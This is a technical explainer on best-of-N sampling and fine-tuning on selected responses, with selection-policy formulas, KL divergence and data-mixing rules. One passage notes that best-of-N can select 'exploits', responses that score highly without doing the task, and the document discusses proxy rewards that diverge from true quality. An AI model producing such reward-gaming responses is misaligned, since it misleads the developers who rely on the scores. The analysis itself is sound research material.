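# Best-of-N sampling as a selection policy, and training on the responses it selects

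## What best-of-N sampling is and how its output becomes training data

Best-of-N sampling is a way to get better output from a language model. The model generates N responses to the same prompt, a scorer gives each response a number, and the procedure keeps the response with the highest number. A developer can show that response to a user. They can also collect such responses over thousands of prompts and train the model on them, hoping it will then produce responses of that quality on the first attempt.

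Many groups run this training step, but Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that it has no standard implementation. This makes it harder to run the step or judge someone else's run, because choices that seem like minor details, such as how many responses to keep per prompt or what to do when two of them score the same, change which responses the model learns to imitate.

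### Policies, rewards and two measures of change

A prompt, x, is the text a model receives, and a response, y, is the text it generates. The model generates a response one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens gives the probability of the whole response, π(y|x). A language model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses for each prompt. Such a distribution is called a policy, a term borrowed from reinforcement learning. The reference policy, π_ref, is the model that generates the N candidate responses.

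The sampling settings are part of the reference policy. The main one is temperature, which controls how often the model picks less probable tokens. At temperature zero, all N candidates are normally identical, so selecting among them has no effect.

The reward, r(x, y), is the number the scorer gives a response. For open-ended tasks the scorer is usually a reward model, a network that predicts human preferences. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, showed labelers two summaries of the same Reddit post and asked which was better. They then took a language model that could already summarise, added an output layer that produces a single number, and trained it to minimise

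−log σ( r(x, y_better) − r(x, y_worse) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

This loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so a score means little on its own. A gap of 1 corresponds to a predicted 73% chance that a labeler prefers the higher-scored response. Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, so any transformation that preserves that order leaves the selection unchanged, as Stiennon and colleagues point out.

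Other scorers include judge models, which are general language models instructed to grade responses, and verifiers, which give one of two rewards depending on whether a response passes or fails. Verifiers suit tasks with a known answer.

Any scorer's output is a proxy reward. The true reward is the quality that the score is supposed to measure, and the two can differ in specific ways. For example, the summarisation reward models favoured length. When labelers had improved a summary by making it shorter, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model preferred the improved version 62.6% of the time, while human evaluators preferred it 76.4% of the time. Selecting on that model's score would favour long summaries somewhat more than people do.

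Selection shifts probability from some responses to others. KL divergence measures how far a policy π has moved from the reference policy:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

Each response contributes the natural log of the factor by which its probability has changed, weighted by its probability under the new policy. The total is zero when the two policies are identical. It would be infinite if the new policy could produce a response that the reference policy never could, but this can't happen with best-of-N because every candidate is sampled from the reference policy.

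*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) calculates the KL divergence between the best-of-N policy and the original model in a toy case. The model has two possible outputs, each with probability 1/2, and their rewards are 0 and 1. Best-of-2 returns the worse output only when both draws are the worse one, which happens a quarter of the time. The KL divergence is then ¼·log(½) + ¾·log(3/2), or about 0.13. With N = 4, the worse output is returned one time in sixteen and the divergence is about 0.46. The divergence cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69, because the probability of the better output can at most double.

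People track this divergence because a small value suggests that the model has kept its other abilities. It is a rough gauge, and it doesn't measure whether the change improved the model.

Win rate is the probability that a policy's response beats one from the reference policy, counting a tie as half a win. In the toy case, best-of-2 has a win rate of 0.625 and best-of-4 has one of about 0.72. The maximum is 0.75, because even a policy that always gives the better output ties with the reference policy half the time. Win rate also depends on whether the responses are judged by the scorer that made the selection or by people, since the two can disagree.

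### The four steps on one prompt

The first step is to choose prompts, such as "A train leaves at 14:50 and arrives at 17:05. How long is the journey?" In the second step, the reference policy generates N responses, four in this example. The third step is to score the responses and select the one with the highest score. The responses and scores below are invented for illustration.

| Response | Reward model | Verifier |
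|---|---|---|
| "2 hours 15 minutes." | 1.1 | pass |
| "14:50 to 16:50 is 2 hours, and 15 minutes more makes 17:05, so 2 hours 15 minutes." | 2.3 | pass |
| "1705 − 1450 = 255, so 2 hours 55 minutes." | 0.4 | fail |
| "3 hours 15 minutes." | −0.6 | fail |

With the reward model, best-of-4 keeps the answer that shows its working. That answer scores 1.2 higher than the bare answer, which corresponds to a predicted 77% chance that a labeler would prefer it. The verifier passes both correct answers without ranking them, so a separate rule is needed to decide whether to keep both or, if only one, which one.

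The selection rule is the procedure for choosing which of N scored responses to accept. The tie rule is the part of it used to choose between responses with the same top reward.

If the same prompt is run again, the four draws will differ, and the accepted response may differ too. The accepted response therefore has its own probability distribution, called the selection policy π_sel. The reference policy and the selection rule together determine π_sel. When the rule accepts one response with the highest reward, π_sel is the best-of-N policy.

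The fourth step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which means training a model to raise the probability of given responses to given prompts. For one accepted response the loss is

L = − Σ_t log π_θ(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1)),

where y_t is the t-th token of the response and θ stands for the weights that training adjusts. The sum runs over the response only. In the standard set-up that Lambert describes, the prompt's tokens stay in the model's input but a mask removes them from the loss, so the model learns to answer the question about the train and not to compose it.

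If a response has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the loss is 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11, or 1.02. This equals minus the log of 0.36, the probability of the whole response, so lowering the loss is the same as making the response more probable.

In this plain form of the step, the rejected responses contribute nothing to the loss. The reward only determines which response is selected, so a response that won by 1.2 and one that won by 0.01 count equally in the loss.

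### Answering with the best response, or training on it

A developer who stops after the third step and shows the selected response to a user does not change the model's weights. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) applied this method to a model that answered questions by searching the web, sampling 4, 16 or 64 answers and returning the one a reward model ranked highest. Human labelers preferred the largest model's best-of-64 answers to its unselected answers 68% of the time. When the model was instead trained by reinforcement learning against the same reward model, which does change the weights, labelers preferred its answers to the same baseline 58% of the time. One explanation the paper offers is that the model visits many more websites over 64 attempts, and the reward model can compare the results after the browsing is done.

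Selecting at this stage requires N generations and N scorings for every request. Training on the selected responses moves that computation into data preparation, after which each request needs only one generation. But the scorer then no longer filters out bad responses, and a developer who comes to distrust it cannot just replace it. The developer has to return to an earlier checkpoint or put the model through another round of training.

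Training a model on correct answers sampled from it can capture part of the benefit of repeated sampling in a single answer. *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) gives figures that bear on this, although its many-sample baseline was a majority vote over 100 answers and not best-of-N. After ordinary SFT, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model solved 35.9% of the test problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, with one answer each. Training with correct solutions sampled from that model raised the figure to 41.7%. Majority voting raised the SFT model's score to 48.7% with no further training, and the newly trained model's score to 52.7%, so sampling still helped after training.

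### From a test of metrics to a training method

Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-N mainly to test how far a metric can be optimized before it stops tracking human judgement, since raising N is an easy way to optimize it further. They called the technique simple and inefficient, raised N as high as 2048, and had labelers judge the selected summaries. Summaries selected by ROUGE, a standard measure of word overlap with a human-written summary, stopped improving sooner and at a lower quality than summaries selected by the reward models.

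That project trained later reward models on comparisons that included summaries earlier reward models had selected from batches of 8 to 512, but it did not yet train the summariser on selected summaries. A year later, Nakano and colleagues made selection part of the system itself. Their best model was a fine-tuned GPT-3 with best-of-64 sampling.

Training a model on its own filtered output has several origins. Yuan and colleagues cite work from 2022 that sampled solutions to reasoning problems, filtered them and fine-tuned a model on those that remained. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, April 2023), short for "reward ranked fine-tuning", is an early and very explicit version that uses a learned reward. For each prompt in a batch, the current model generates K responses, the reward model ranks them, and the model trains on the top one. The improved model then generates the responses for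 the next batch. Dong and colleagues describe this as learning repeatedly from the best-of-K policy.

RAFT was appealing partly because it samples, scores and trains in separate stages, with only one model loaded at a time. PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm at the time, typically required four models in memory at once. Dong and colleagues describe RRHF, from the same months, as a closely related method that drew its responses from a wider range of sources. Meta used a version of this procedure for Llama 2 the same year.

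In August 2023, Yuan and colleagues described a procedure they called "rejection sampling fine-tuning", or RFT, which differs from RAFT in almost every design choice. They sampled 100 solutions per question and discarded those with a wrong answer or faulty arithmetic. From the rest, they kept one solution for each distinct list of equations, which left about five per question for the 7-billion-parameter model. They added these to the original training solutions and fine-tuned again from the pretrained model, whereas RAFT continues training the current model.

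*Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025) describes another version of rejection fine-tuning, in which a separate teacher model such as GPT-4 writes the candidates and the filter keeps every one that reaches the known answer. The recipes seem to vary even more than Lambert's remark about the missing canonical implementation suggests. They all sample responses, keep some by score and run SFT on those, but they share nothing else, so "rejection-sampling fine-tuning" has to be understood in that broad sense.

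### Rejection sampling in the statistical sense

The name "rejection sampling" comes from statistics, where it has a narrower meaning: a method for sampling from a target distribution p when you can only draw from another distribution q. You find a constant M such that p(y) never exceeds M·q(y), draw y from q, and accept it with probability p(y) / (M·q(y)). The accepted samples follow p exactly, and each one takes M draws from q on average.

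If the target in the earlier two-output model gives the worse output probability 1/4 and the better one 3/4, then M is 1.5. The rule accepts every better output and one in three of the worse ones, so the accepted draws match the target's three-to-one ratio of better to worse outputs.

Best-of-2 produces the same distribution differently. It always draws two outputs and accepts one, so whether it accepts a given output depends on the other. A worse output is accepted if the other is no better. Statistical rejection sampling judges each draw separately, accepting it with a probability computed from a target distribution specified in advance. Best-of-N has no such target, and its distribution results from comparing the draws. In best-of-N, "rejection" means discarding the other N − 1 responses.

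*Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) applied the statistical method to language models to generate pairs of responses for preference training. The target distribution is proportional to π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β), where β sets how much to trust the reward. The method accepts a response with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest reward among the remaining candidates. With β = 0.5, the paper's default, it always accepts the top one of the four answers about the train and accepts the bare "2 hours 15 minutes" 9% of the time. With β = 5, it accepts the bare answer 79% of the time and even "3 hours 15 minutes" 56% of the time.

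As β goes to zero, only the top response survives, so Liu and colleagues call the common practice a special case of their method. This is true only for a fixed batch of N candidates. In the same limit, their target distribution puts all its probability on the highest-reward response the model could ever give, while best-of-4 in the two-output case still misses that response one time in sixteen. For the same reason, they go too far in saying that best-of-N relies on the reward model "without any regularization". A small N limits how far selection can move the output from the model's own distribution, and for best-of-2 the divergence is 0.13.

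Some procedures in language-model research do fit the statistical definition. One is keeping every response that passes a verifier. Each response is accepted or rejected independently of the others, so the accepted responses follow the reference policy's distribution restricted to passing answers. Another is rewind-and-repeat, as Beirami and colleagues call it, which draws responses one at a time until one reaches a reward threshold. In the two-output case, with the threshold at 1, rewind-and-repeat needs two draws on average and never returns the worse output, whereas best-of-2 always uses two draws and returns the worse output a quarter of the time. Beirami and colleagues conclude that rewind-and-repeat raises the reward more for a given amount of computation, and that best-of-N gives a better win rate for a given KL divergence.

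## Writing the selection rule as a policy

When there are only two possible outputs, we can work out how often best-of-2 returns each one by counting cases. A language model has too many possible responses for this, so we need a formula for how selection changes their probabilities.

### Rules and the distributions they produce

For a fixed prompt x, let y_1 to y_N be the N independent draws from the reference policy. Formally, a selection rule is a map from these draws and their rewards to a position k, and y_k is the accepted response. The rule may use chance, for example by flipping a coin between two responses with equal rewards, so the selection policy averages over both the draws and the coin flips:

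π_sel(y|x) = P(y_k = y)

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that the whole procedure is a policy in the same sense as a language model. Running the procedure samples a response from this policy, π_sel. But unlike a language model, π_sel has no token probabilities to multiply, so we can't directly compute the probability of a given response.

The definition also covers bad rules. Always accepting the first draw, whatever its reward, reproduces π_ref, and always accepting the draw with the lowest reward gives worst-of-N.

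Some selection rules cannot be written as a policy that depends only on a single prompt. Lambert arranges the rewards for a set of prompts in a matrix, with one row per prompt. Best-of-N selects the response with the highest reward in each row. Another rule selects the responses with the K highest rewards anywhere in the matrix. In Lambert's example, with five prompts and four responses each, the top five rewards include two responses to the third prompt and none to the fifth. Whether this second rule accepts a response depends on the rewards for responses to other prompts. The results below are for rules that accept exactly one response per prompt.

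### The best-of-N formula

Suppose that no two responses have the same reward. (Equal rewards need a tie rule, which affects the answer.) For each response y, define two probabilities under the reference policy:

- F(y) is the probability that a single draw has a reward at most r(y).
- F⁻(y) is the probability that a single draw has a reward strictly below r(y).

The difference F(y) − F⁻(y) is π_ref(y), because y is the only response with its reward.

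Beirami and colleagues derive the best-of-N policy by treating each draw as a point on the line from 0 to 1. They arrange the responses along the line from lowest reward to highest and give each a segment as long as its probability, so response y occupies the segment from F⁻(y) to F(y). Drawing a response from the model is then equivalent to picking a point on the line uniformly at random and taking the response whose segment contains it.

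N draws correspond to N such points. The segments are in order of reward, so the rightmost point marks the response that best-of-N returns. The rightmost point lies to the left of a position t only if all N points do, which has probability t^N. The probability that it lands in y's segment is therefore

π_sel(y) = F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N.

One of the paper's examples has three possible responses, with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 from worst to best. With N = 4, best-of-N selects the worst response with probability 0.3⁴ = 0.0081, the middle one with probability 0.9⁴ − 0.3⁴ = 0.6480, and the best one with probability 1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.3439.

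| | Worst | Middle | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segment | 0 to 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.9 to 1 |
| Reference policy | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Best-of-2 | 0.09 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.0081 | 0.6480 | 0.3439 |
| Best-of-16 | below 0.0001 | 0.1853 | 0.8147 |

At N = 2, the middle response gains probability, mostly from the worst response, but by N = 16 the best response has displaced it. Training on best-of-2 output may therefore reinforce mediocre responses that a larger N would remove.

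Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, write the same probability as a sum over i, the number of copies of y among the draws:

π_sel(y) = Σ_{i=1}^{N} C(N, i) · F⁻(y)^(N−i) · π_ref(y)^i

Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the N draws. Each term is the probability that exactly i draws are y and all the others score lower. For the middle response with N = 4, the single-copy term (i = 1) contributes 0.0648 of the 0.6480, because a model with three possible responses often produces the same response more than once. Long responses from a real model hardly ever repeat, so the single-copy term, N·π_ref(y)·F⁻(y)^(N−1), is nearly the whole sum.

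### Acceptance probability and the factor-N cap

A second form of the policy holds for every rule that accepts exactly one of N draws. The probability that draw number i is y and that the rule accepts it equals π_ref(y) times the probability of acceptance given that the draw is y. The rule accepts only one draw, so these N events cannot happen together and their probabilities add up. Writing a(y) for the acceptance probability averaged over the N positions gives

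π_sel(y) = N · π_ref(y) · a(y).

The left side sums to 1 over all responses, so the average of a(y) under the reference policy must be 1/N. This is true of every selection rule, so good and bad rules differ only in which responses they give a higher a(y). Since a(y) is a probability, it is at most 1, and selection can make a response at most N times as likely as it was under the reference policy. If the model generates some response one time in a million, best-of-64 returns it at most 64 times in a million, however high its reward.

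In the three-response example with N = 4, the acceptance probabilities are 0.00675, 0.27 and 0.85975. Their average, weighted by the responses' original probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, is 0.25. The rule can accept a draw of the worst response only if the other three draws are the same response, which has probability 0.027, and it then picks that draw with probability 1/4. It rejects a draw of the best response only when it picks another copy of that response. Multiplying the acceptance probabilities by N gives 0.027, 1.08 and 3.439, the factors by which selection changes the three responses' probabilities.

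Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, derive the general version of this count, and it leads back to F^N − F⁻^N. It becomes much simpler when rewards vary continuously and copies never occur. A draw then wins if the other N − 1 draws all score lower, so a(y) = F(y)^(N−1) and the probability of y changes by the factor

N · F(y)^(N−1).

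Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove this as the continuous counterpart of the formula for distinct responses. Under the continuous formula, a response becomes more likely with N = 2 if it scores above the median. It has to beat 63% of the model's responses with N = 4, 83% with N = 16, and 94% with N = 64.

The factor depends only on how a response ranks among the model's other responses, so it can be estimated without knowing any response's probability. This helps developers who use a model through an interface that returns only text. Schweisthal and colleagues start from a log of one response per prompt, each with a measurement of its true reward. They sample more responses to the same prompt and count how many the logged response outscores. Suppose it beats 8 of 10 fresh samples, none of them is a copy of it, and N is 4.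 Of the 120 groups of three fresh samples, 56 contain only samples that it beats, so the estimated factor is 4 × 56/120, or 1.87. Averaging the logged rewards with these factors as weights estimates the true reward that best-of-4 would earn, without deploying it. The full estimator adds a model that predicts rewards, and the estimate remains correct on average even if that model is wrong.

The weighting leaves less usable data as N grows, because a few high-ranking responses carry most of the weight. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) measures this kind of loss by an effective sample size, the number of samples divided by the average squared weight. For best-of-N with continuous rewards, the average squared weight is N²/(2N − 1), so a thousand logged responses are equivalent to about 438 for evaluating best-of-4 and about 31 for evaluating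 best-of-64.

### A limit on sets of responses

Developers usually care about a class of responses, such as all the correct answers or all those with an invented citation, more than about any single one. Let E be such a set. To accept a response in E, a rule needs at least one draw from E, and the probability that all N draws miss it is (1 − π_ref(E))^N. Every rule that accepts one of N draws therefore satisfies

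π_sel(E) ≤ 1 − (1 − π_ref(E))^N.

If 1% of a model's answers to a question are correct, even a rule with a perfect scorer can select a correct one from 16 answers no more than 14.9% of the time. Reaching 95% would take at least 299 draws.

Best-of-N reaches the limit whenever E consists of all responses above some reward, because if any draw lands in such a set, the highest-scoring draw is in it too. In the three-response example with N = 4, the limit is 1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.3439 for the set containing only the best response and 1 − 0.3⁴ = 0.9919 for the set containing the top two. Best-of-4 gives exactly these probabilities. So best-of-N exceeds any given reward threshold at least as often as any other way of accepting one of N draws.

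For other sets, best-of-N can fall well short of the limit. The middle response alone has a limit of 0.9744, but best-of-4 returns it with probability only 0.648, because it returns the best response whenever both appear. If the proxy reward ranks some wrong answers above right ones, the right answers are not a top-reward set, and the limit is only an upper bound on how often best-of-N returns one.

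The limit on sets is stricter than the factor-N cap. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) considers all policies that make no response more than M times as likely as it is under the original model. Among these, the policy with the highest win rate on the score puts all its probability on the top 1/M of the model's responses. With M = 4, the factor-4 cap allows a policy to return a top-quarter response every time, but a rule that chooses one of four draws can do so at most 68% of the time (1 − 0.75⁴). As N grows, the share that best-of-N puts on the top 1/N falls towards 63%. Rewind-and-repeat, which keeps drawing until a response reaches a threshold, can return a top-quarter response every time. It needs four draws on average, but it can continue when the first four fail.

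In both results, the reference policy strictly limits what selection can find. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) gives a related guarantee by comparing best-of-N with a better policy for the task. Let c be how often the better policy gives a response that it produces at least M times as often as the reference policy does. If c is at most one half, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and N is at least 2M·log(1/ε), then best-of-N's average reward is at most c + ε below the better policy's. With M = 10 and ε = 0.05, 60 draws are enough. The guarantee assumes that selection uses the true reward. A companion result uses constructed pass-or-fail rewards to show that best-of-N needs the reference policy to cover the better policy's responses in this way.

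The same constraint applies to undesirable responses. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that best-of-N can return an exploit, a response that earns a high score without doing the task, only if the base model generates it. How often best-of-N returns an exploit depends on the exploit's probability under the base model and the number of draws. If an exploit made up 0.1% of responses and always outscored all other responses, best-of-N would select it 1.6% of the time at N = 16 and 64% of the time at N = 1,024.

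### Only the ranking of rewards matters

A strictly increasing change to the rewards does not affect best-of-N, because the reward enters the formula only through F and F⁻, which depend on whether one reward is above another. Amini and colleagues consider this a practical advantage, since reinforcement learning algorithms are notoriously sensitive to reward scale.

The change may even differ from prompt to prompt, because best-of-N never compares scores across prompts. If a reward model rates every answer to one question 0.5 too high, best-of-N still selects the same response. The same error can change the selection when we take the K highest rewards overall. In Lambert's example, adding 0.5 to every score for the fifth prompt would not change the best response per prompt, but it would give that prompt at least three of the five overall places, where it previously had none.

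The word "strictly" matters because rounding can make two different scores equal, and the selection can then depend on the tie rule where it did not before.

### Comparison with the exponentially reweighted policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually aims at a different policy, the one that maximises

E_π[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average reward under the policy π. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and β sets its strength. The solution is the exponentially reweighted policy, which Liu and colleagues also use as the target for statistical rejection sampling:

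π_β(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1.

Unlike best-of-N, which uses only the order of the rewards, the exponentially reweighted policy also uses their sizes. If the three responses in the running example have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and β is 1, this policy is (0.112, 0.611, 0.277). If the best response's reward rises from 2 to 10, the policy becomes (0.0001, 0.0007, 0.9991). Best-of-4 gives (0.0081, 0.6480, 0.3439) in both cases. A single score that is far too high can therefore give one response nearly all of the probability under the exponentially reweighted policy, while best-of-N multiplies a response's probability by at most N. But best-of-N also ignores the size of a response's lead when that response really is much better.

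Adjusting β does not generally make the two policies agree. With rewards of 0, 1 and 2, exponential reweighting favours the middle response over the worst by the same factor as it favours the best over the middle. No β can therefore reproduce best-of-4, which favours the middle over the worst by a factor of 40 and the best over the middle by a factor of 3.2. Beirami and colleagues plot both families of policies for these three probabilities and find that the two can differ greatly.

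Balasundaram and Rameshwar work out exactly when the two policies coincide for continuous rewards. The best-of-N factor N·F^(N−1) has to be proportional to exp(r/β), and solving for F gives

F = exp( (r − b) / (β(N − 1)) ) for rewards r up to a maximum b.

The amount by which a response falls short of the maximum reward must follow an exponential distribution with mean β(N − 1). If the average shortfall is 1, best-of-2 matches β = 1 and best-of-4 matches β = 1/3. There is no particular reason to expect a learned reward model to produce scores distributed this way.

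With finitely many responses, the two policies agree only approximately, even in this case. Balasundaram and Rameshwar consider d equally likely responses with rewards of the matching form, and show that the KL divergence between the policies is about N/(8(N − 2)d²) when N is at least 4. For N = 10 and d = 100, that is about 0.000016.

The best-of-N policy and the KL-regularised policy also provably become close for long outputs, in the sense that the KL divergence between them per token goes to zero. This extends an earlier result for independent tokens to outputs in which each token depends on recent ones. The theorem requires the reward to be a sum of local contributions and N to grow exponentially with the length of the output. At a divergence budget of 0.1 per token, an output of 100 tokens needs N = e^10, about 22,000, and one of 1,000 tokens needs e^100. The theorem is therefore weak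 support for treating best-of-16 on long answers as a substitute for KL-regularised training on the same reward.

### Selection as optimisation of a reshaped reward

Selection is still exactly connected to KL-regularised optimisation, but with a different reward. Anil, Haque and colleagues (2025) show this in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* for a broad family of rules they call generalised rejection sampling. Each rule accepts a sample with a probability that may depend on the sample, its reward, its rank in the batch and the other samples, and may accept several samples or none. They call fine-tuning on the accepted samples GRAFT.

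Their result is that the accepted samples follow the policy that maximises

E_π[ r̂(y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), where r̂(y) = β · log a(y).

The proof is short when the selection policy is written using the acceptance probability a(y). The policy is proportional to π_ref(y)·a(y), and a(y) = exp(log a(y)), so it is an exponentially reweighted policy with r/β = log a(y). The value of β is arbitrary because, with r = β log a(y), it multiplies both terms of the objective.

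The same algebra would work for almost any policy. If a policy only produces responses the reference model can produce, it is optimal for a reward equal to the log of its probability ratio to π_ref. The result gives the exact form of the reshaped reward for each rule, but because the algebra is so general, it does not show that selection optimises the developer's original reward under a KL penalty. Classical rejection sampling does preserve the original reward. It accepts a response with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is at least as high as any reward, so the reshaped reward is r minus a constant.

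Anil and colleagues were mainly interested in diffusion models, which generate images and other data by removing noise in steps. The probability of a finished image is intractable to compute for these models, so a training method can't compute the KL penalty directly. Training on selected samples applies such a penalty implicitly.

For best-of-N with continuous rewards, a(y) is F(y)^(N−1), so the reshaped reward with β = 1 is

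(N − 1) · log F(y).

Anil and colleagues give the reshaped reward as N·log F when one sample is kept, but their general formula gives (N − 1)·log F. At N = 1 nothing is selected, so the reshaped reward must be constant, which holds for (N − 1)·log F but not for N·log F.

Dividing the whole objective by N − 1 shows that best-of-N maximises the average of log F with a KL penalty of strength 1/(N − 1), which is 1/3 for best-of-4 and 1/63 for best-of-64. Raising N therefore has the same kind of effect as lowering β, but the reward here is log F, which depends only on a response's rank.

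The logarithm also shows where in the ranking selection has the most effect. For N = 4, the reshaped reward is −2.08 for a response at the median, −0.32 at the 90th percentile and −0.03 at the 99th. Moving from the 10th percentile to the median multiplies a response's relative chances by 125, but moving from the 90th to the 99th multiplies them by only 1.33. Best-of-4 is therefore good at removing poor responses but discriminates little among good ones. At N = 64, moving from the 90th to the 99th percentile multiplies the chances by about 400.

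Amini and colleagues derive the same expression differently. They look for a policy close to best-of-N and show that their objective is bounded below by (N − 1) times the average of log F⁻, minus the KL divergence from the reference policy. With continuous rewards, F⁻ and F are equal and the best-of-N policy maximises this bound.

The choice between F and F⁻ matters a lot when single responses have large probabilities. In the three-response example with N = 4, using log F⁻ as the reward gives (0, 0.18, 0.82) and using log F gives (0.01, 0.80, 0.18). The true best-of-4 policy lies between them, at (0.01, 0.65, 0.34). The continuous formula is a good approximation for long free-form answers, because each one is very improbable, but a question that the model answers in a word or two requires the exact formula F^N − F⁻^N.

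## How many responses to accept per prompt

The best-of-N formula describes one prompt at a time, but a training set combines many prompts, and the selection rule also determines how much of the data each one supplies. If a rule accepts m(x) responses to prompt x on average, that prompt's share of the dataset is m(x) divided by the total over all prompts. Best-of-N accepts one response per prompt, so every prompt has the same share. Other rules let the shares differ, usually to keep out bad responses or to collect more good ones.

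### Five rules

A developer who has scored N responses to each prompt can accept:

- exactly one response per prompt, the one with the highest reward
- the K responses with the highest rewards over all prompts
- every response whose reward reaches a fixed threshold
- every response that passes a verifier, sometimes up to a limit per prompt
- at most one passing response per prompt, dropping the prompt if none passes

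This table gives the rewards in Lambert's example of five prompts with four responses each. The last column adds a threshold of 0.6.

| Prompt | Rewards | Best per prompt | Top five overall | 0.6 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7, 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8, 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9, 0.7 | 0.9, 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8, 0.6 |
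| 5 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.6 | none | 0.6 |

The top five responses overall have an average reward of 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best response to each prompt. The whole gain comes from replacing the response to prompt 5, which has a reward of 0.6, with a second response to prompt 3. If prompt 5 were the only one about tax law, choosing the top five overall would raise the average reward by 0.02 but leave the model with no training on tax law.

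A threshold of 0.7 would accept the same five responses as the top-five rule. Taking the top K overall is always equivalent to using a threshold equal to the K-th highest reward, which is known only after scoring. Choosing K fixes the size of the dataset, while choosing a threshold in advance fixes the minimum reward for acceptance.

Unlike best-of-N, both rules need scores that are comparable across prompts. The usual training loss for reward models doesn't enforce this, because it only compares responses to the same prompt. Best-of-N needs only the order of responses within a prompt, but even that can be wrong. In an example from *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge gives the same top score to four responses whose true qualities are 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, so best-of-N picks among them at random and the expected quality is 0.74.

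A developer who wants more data without comparing prompts can keep the best K of the N responses to each one. For continuous rewards, Anil and colleagues give the acceptance probability of a response as

a(y) = Σ_{k=0}^{K−1} C(N−1, k) · F(y)^(N−1−k) · (1 − F(y))^k

Each term is the probability that exactly k of the other N − 1 draws score higher. The rule accepts K draws out of N, so a(y) averages K/N, and selection multiplies a response's probability by (N/K)·a(y). This factor is at most N/K, because a(y) is at most 1. At K = N the rule accepts every draw, so the probabilities don't change.

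With four draws, the win rate of an accepted response is 0.8 if the developer keeps one, 0.7 if they keep two, and 0.6 if they keep three. The win rate also depends on whether the developer ranks all the draws together. Keeping the top four of 16 draws gives 0.85, while splitting the same 16 into four groups of four and keeping the best of each gives 0.8.

### How the rule reweights prompts

With a verifier, the effect on the mix of prompts depends on each prompt's pass rate p, the probability that a single response passes. Keeping every correct response accepts an average of N·p responses per prompt. Keeping at most one accepts an average of 1 − (1 − p)^N, the probability that at least one passes. The table shows the resulting shares for three prompts with N = 8.

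| Rule | Pass rate 0.9 | Pass rate 0.5 | Pass rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every correct response | 60% | 33% | 7% |
| Up to four correct | 48% | 42% | 10% |
| Up to two correct | 42% | 42% | 16% |
| At most one correct | 39% | 39% | 22% |
| Exactly one, correct if possible | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Keeping every correct response gives the easiest of the three prompts nine times as much data as the hardest. Sampling more doesn't reduce this imbalance, because the expected number of correct responses, N·p, grows in the same proportion for every prompt. Sampling more does help when the number of responses accepted per prompt is capped. With a cap of one and N = 64, the hardest prompt almost always has a correct response, so the three prompts contribute nearly equal amounts of data.

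Within a prompt, the accepted correct responses follow the same distribution under all these rules, provided that the developer chooses at random among the passing ones. The limit therefore changes how much weight each prompt has and how many different examples the model sees for it, but not which kinds of correct response it favours. (Choosing among passing responses by some other criterion does change that.)

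Removing duplicates also changes the distribution of accepted answers within a prompt. Anil and colleagues propose accepting one copy of each distinct passing sample. They used this rule when generating molecules, where a model might otherwise fill the dataset with copies of one stable structure. Suppose a prompt has two passing answers, which the model gives with probabilities 0.4 and 0.1. If we draw eight responses and keep every correct one, the two answers make up 80% and 20% of the accepted data. If we keep one copy of each, they make up 63% and 37%. The common answer loses weight for the same reason the easy prompt does under a limit of one response per prompt.

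### When every response fails

A rule that must accept one response per prompt accepts a wrong one whenever all N responses are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − p)^N. For the three prompts above with N = 8, this happens 43% of the time on the hardest prompt and almost never on the other two, so about 14% of the dataset is wrong.

In *Aryabhata*, Rastogi, Dharashivkar and Varma (2025) sampled four solutions to each of about 130,000 questions for India's Joint Entrance Examination and compared the final answers with the known answers.

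| Correct out of four | Questions | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31,470 | 0 |
| 1 | 9,647 | 9,647 |
| 2 | 9,066 | 18,132 |
| 3 | 12,643 | 37,929 |
| 4 | 67,247 | 268,988 |

Forcing one acceptance per question would have put 31,470 wrong solutions into the dataset, 24% of the total.

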